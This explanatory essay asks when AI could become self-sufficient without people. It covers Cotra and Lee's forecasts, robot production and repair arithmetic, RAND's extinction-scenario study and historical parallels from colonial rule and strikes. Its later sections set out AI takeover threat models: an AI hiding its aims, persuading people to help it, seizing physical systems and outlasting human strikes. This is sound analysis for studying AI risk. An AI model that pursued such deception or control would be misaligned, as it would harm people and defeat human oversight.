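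In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds for machines in any sector of the economy. They reach "adequacy" when they can produce anything at all without people, however slowly. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would slow the sector down more than removing the people would. They reach "supremacy" when the sector would do better without people. Machines that reached adequacy in producing AI, including the chips and power it needs, would be just about self-sufficient.

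By this measure, farming hasn't reached even the first threshold. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve. Cotra says the same has always been true of every major sector. A highly mechanised economy can therefore still be far from able to run without people.

### Ten years or fifty?

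Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. In a 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Part of the disagreement is about what happens before anyone builds the robots. Cotra expects AI to take over AI research within a few years and greatly accelerate it. The resulting systems could learn physical skills, such as mining and electrical engineering, from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks self-sufficiency would then mostly require building enough robots and deploying the AI in enough places.

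Lee accepts that machines might be clever enough within ten years, but he thinks they would still lack bodies, because physical products take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects a combination of engineering problems, the human labour needed for maintenance, and thin profits.

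One company's slow growth is limited evidence about an industry with much more money. But it is a useful warning, because the robot's task was easy and didn't seem to require a new technical breakthrough.

### How many robots are there?

Robot makers produced about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners.

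Humanoid production has since grown very fast. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists a worldwide estimate of 19,100 for the same six months, alongside a Chinese trade group's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites another Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments above 40,000. All these numbers are tiny compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

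Most of the robots aren't doing ordinary jobs, either. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that about 69 per cent of IDC's total went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres. That was down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier, so robots are starting to move into factories and shops. The average price fell over the same period from about $37,000 to just under $30,000.

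A better measure than shipments would be how much work the robots do. The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT, which has made 20,000 of them, has proposed one, described by O’Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*:

work done = active robots × hours worked without help × output compared with a person's

Suppose 1,000 robots each work ten hours a day without help, at 40 per cent of a person's speed. Together they do 4,000 hours of human work a day, as much as 500 people on eight-hour shifts. O'Shei thinks most companies would struggle with the hours worked without help, because a robot can be switched on all day but often need an operator's help or stand idle to cool down.

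### How long do they keep working?

In October 2026 the American company Figure AI had one of its humanoids walk on a treadmill for nine days. It covered about 560 kilometres in 1.2 million steps, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). This is good evidence of how durable its legs are. But a cable supplied its power, so the test did not cover its battery, and the robot had nothing to carry, avoid or repair.

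Two trials the following month came closer to real work. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, reports that AGIBOT put six humanoids in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. Together they handled 1,730 tasks, and four finished the shift. Of the other two, one couldn't stock shelves, and one left the shop after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin. In the same week, two Xiaomi humanoids sorted parts in a factory for eight hours with no reported malfunctions, but the company wouldn't say how many parts they sorted.

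Four robots out of six is impressive for a full day in a shop, but would be far too few if robots alone were looking after a power station. The failures also came from the kind of small surprises that shop assistants handle every day without thinking.

People still work faster than the humanoid robots that carmakers are trying out, Carscoops reported in August in *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Demonstration videos can mislead because they might show the one success in a hundred attempts, Newman warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026). Newman also writes that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single robot fingertip, but none has made sensors that small that can withstand heavy use.

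Lee considers durability at least as important as dexterity. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. A robot that must return to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out would be a bad investment for any company.

For machines living without people, it would be worse than a bad investment, because robots would have to do the repairs. The share of the robots' work that goes on keeping one another running is:

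share spent on repairs = robot work per repair ÷ robot work between breakdowns

If each robot breaks down after every seven days of work, and each repair takes two days of robot work, including making the spare part, then repairs take up 29 per cent of all the robots' work. If each repair takes seven days, the robots do nothing except repair one another, and adding more robots doesn't help. If they run for 700 days between breakdowns, even a seven-day repair uses only 1 per cent of their work.

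The work of repairing a robot is easy to underestimate because it includes a share of the work done at the factory that makes elbow motors and at the mine that supplies the factory's copper. People now do nearly all of this work, so nobody knows how much work each repair would take in a robot society.

### How fast could production grow?

Cotra asked Lee whether he would trust a trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started, and that costs fall predictably as production rises. He doubted that improvements in reliability were as predictable. He expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype that could match a person to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

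A moderate difference in how fast robot shipments grow is enough to account for the gap between Cotra's forecast and Lee's. IDC expects more than 750,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. If shipments then doubled every year and no robot wore out, the total from 2030 onwards would pass 100 million early in 2037, about a year after Cotra's ten years are up. If they doubled every three years, which Denain and Rivière give as the average for robots of all types, the total would not pass 100 million until about 2045. That is close to the earliest date that sounds plausible to Lee, which is twenty years away.

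Current growth rates can't show which is right. Production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, but Denain and Rivière consider this trend unreliable because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which is a mature industry, takes about eight years to double.

Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them soared at the end of 2027. Cameras, batteries and bearings wouldn't be a problem, since other industries already use them in huge numbers. The tightest limit would be on precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if nobody else used any. New factories would take six to nine months to build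 in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

Allowing for all this, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Such surges have happened before. In the Second World War, American fighter production went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling.

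These estimates assume that human engineers and factory workers do the building. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Robots could eventually do much of this work and speed up their own production, but only after people had made a great many capable ones. If machines turned on people early in the process, they would lose the workers building their replacements.

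### The mine in Chile

Lee doesn't expect humanoids to take over most jobs. A simpler machine can usually do most of the work more cheaply, as long as a person brings it parts or fixes it when it jams. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire somebody for the rest. Kulkarni (2026), in *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival*, agrees that specialised robots are the ones delivering value in factories today.

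That small remainder could still require a lot of people, because it is spread all over the world. If the chain needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when a machine gets stuck. Others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables.

If a supply chain has 200,000 sites that each used to employ ten people, and machines take over 99 per cent of the work, a tenth of a full-time job remains at each site, or 20,000 full-time jobs in total. But if the sites are too far apart to share workers, the chain still needs 200,000 people, one at each site, with most of them on standby at any given time. Machines could reduce that number by closing remote sites or sending a repair crew round several of them, though the machines at a site would then stand idle after a fault until the crew arrived.

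Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks millions of robots could plausibly support a large AI civilisation one day, with only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, though he admits he hasn't worked it out.

Neither figure comes from a count. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain, record what people and machines do at each step, and track how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. Cheap, reliable robots with bad hands would change his mind somewhat, because people could redesign equipment to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

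### Workers with earpieces

Machines could keep running without skilled people long before they could do so without any people. Cotra describes a weaker milestone, in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work as an AI instructs them. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. But he again thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

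The closest thing to a test so far is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI advice gave novices no clear advantage. But those models weren't watching the novices' hands through a camera, as the AI in Cotra's scenario would be.

This milestone would change how much power each human helper had. A specialist who is one of fifty people who can repair a lithography machine could demand a great deal, because the machines would have trouble replacing her if she refused to work. An unskilled worker who follows instructions through an earpiece would be much easier to replace. Cotra points out that if an AI population needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might manage with a small group of volunteers or captives. Keeping tens of millions at work would take something closer to a government.

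### Machines that copy themselves

Machines may also be able to become self-sufficient without robots and factories. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might direct research that produced very small machines, perhaps partly biological, that could copy themselves from common materials. Such machines would avoid most of Lee's objections, because they would need no gear factory and new copies would replace worn-out machines, so none would need repair. If each machine made one copy a day, and energy and materials held out, a single machine would become about a billion in thirty days.

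Bacteria copy themselves, so physics doesn't rule out machines that do the same. But nobody knows how to make something that can copy itself and also run AI models and build power stations. Lee compares the problem with flight. Engineers can build an aircraft that outperforms a bird in some respects, but they are nowhere near building one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He accepts that sufficiently clever AI would probably find a solution eventually, though it might need an entirely different kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

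Cotra doesn't think anyone can confidently put the probability of this route very low. That is fair, since the route depends on what minds far beyond human ability could discover. For the same reason, little evidence could raise or lower the estimate. Forecasters can measure robot production, but a breakthrough in self-copying machines might give little warning apart from the laboratory experiments that led up to it.

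### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone, without considering whether it would want to.

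The team found that people would be hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of the population would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction through engineered disease or a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet, but thought that both would be immensely difficult to bring about and that neither could happen by accident.

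They found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- It would have to acquire the aim of causing extinction.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to be able to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had collapsed.

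In the team's view, an AI that lacked any one of the four capabilities would fail. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarises the study as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. But Vermeer says somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development over this risk, because people care about AI's benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

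Critics soon objected that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to the three methods RAND had examined. They also argued that the study shouldn't have started from extinction, because people who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about 9 million, surrendered. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction.

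The second objection matters more for a takeover, but the comparison with Rotterdam makes gaining control look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of the country and had soldiers and officials ready to occupy the rest. A machine that frightened a country into surrender would still need somebody to carry out its orders.

### Why dependence discourages killing

AI Impacts argues that an AI that depended on people would not survive killing everyone. To be confident of surviving without them, the AI would first have to test whether it could run its own power grid and make its own chips. People would notice such tests much more easily than they would notice an AI lying about its aims, because a chip factory is hard to hide.

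The argument holds as long as it is unusual for an AI to run a chip factory. If Cotra is right that companies will race to automate their factories, the machines could pass all of these tests in the course of ordinary business. The owners would encourage it, and people who saw it happening would consider it progress.

Dependence on people also deters only a machine that cares about its own future and understands what it depends on. AI Impacts acknowledges that some murderers also kill themselves, and that an AI without long-term goals might do something similar. A machine with poor judgement might believe it could manage the power stations and find out too late that it couldn't.

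People with no intention of helping a takeover may build the robots it would use. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. They recommend favouring specialised designs, so that a hijacked robot could do only a few things. If Lee is right about costs, market forces will favour such designs to some extent anyway. But Vermeer and colleagues admit that few restrictions would be free of economic cost, and a country that wanted general-purpose workers might not accept that cost.

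### Rulers have always needed the ruled

No human ruler has ever been self-sufficient. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed nearly 300 million people in India. They couldn't have grown the food or run the railways themselves, and even their army was mostly Indian. They needed enough people to keep doing their jobs, and enough force and cooperation to deal with those who wouldn't.

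Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for essential physical work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI could rule over people without any robots, and would need independent robots only to rule a world without people.

But needing workers makes a ruler vulnerable. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed a politician named Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled, workers across Germany went on strike, and many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up within days. Machines that depended on people to run the power stations would be even more vulnerable, because a strike there could shut them down. It would also cut off the strikers' water, heating and food supplies, so they would need to be sure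 that the machines would fail before they had to give in.

A ruler doesn't have to replace every worker to survive a strike. In September 1944 Dutch railway workers stopped work to hinder the German army. The Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run military trains, and for several weeks they blocked food shipments to the cities of the western Netherlands. The strike lasted until the end of the war but didn't drive the Germans out. Machines with enough robots to run a few power stations and data centres could survive a strike by their human workers in a similar way, many years before any robot could run the mine in Chile.
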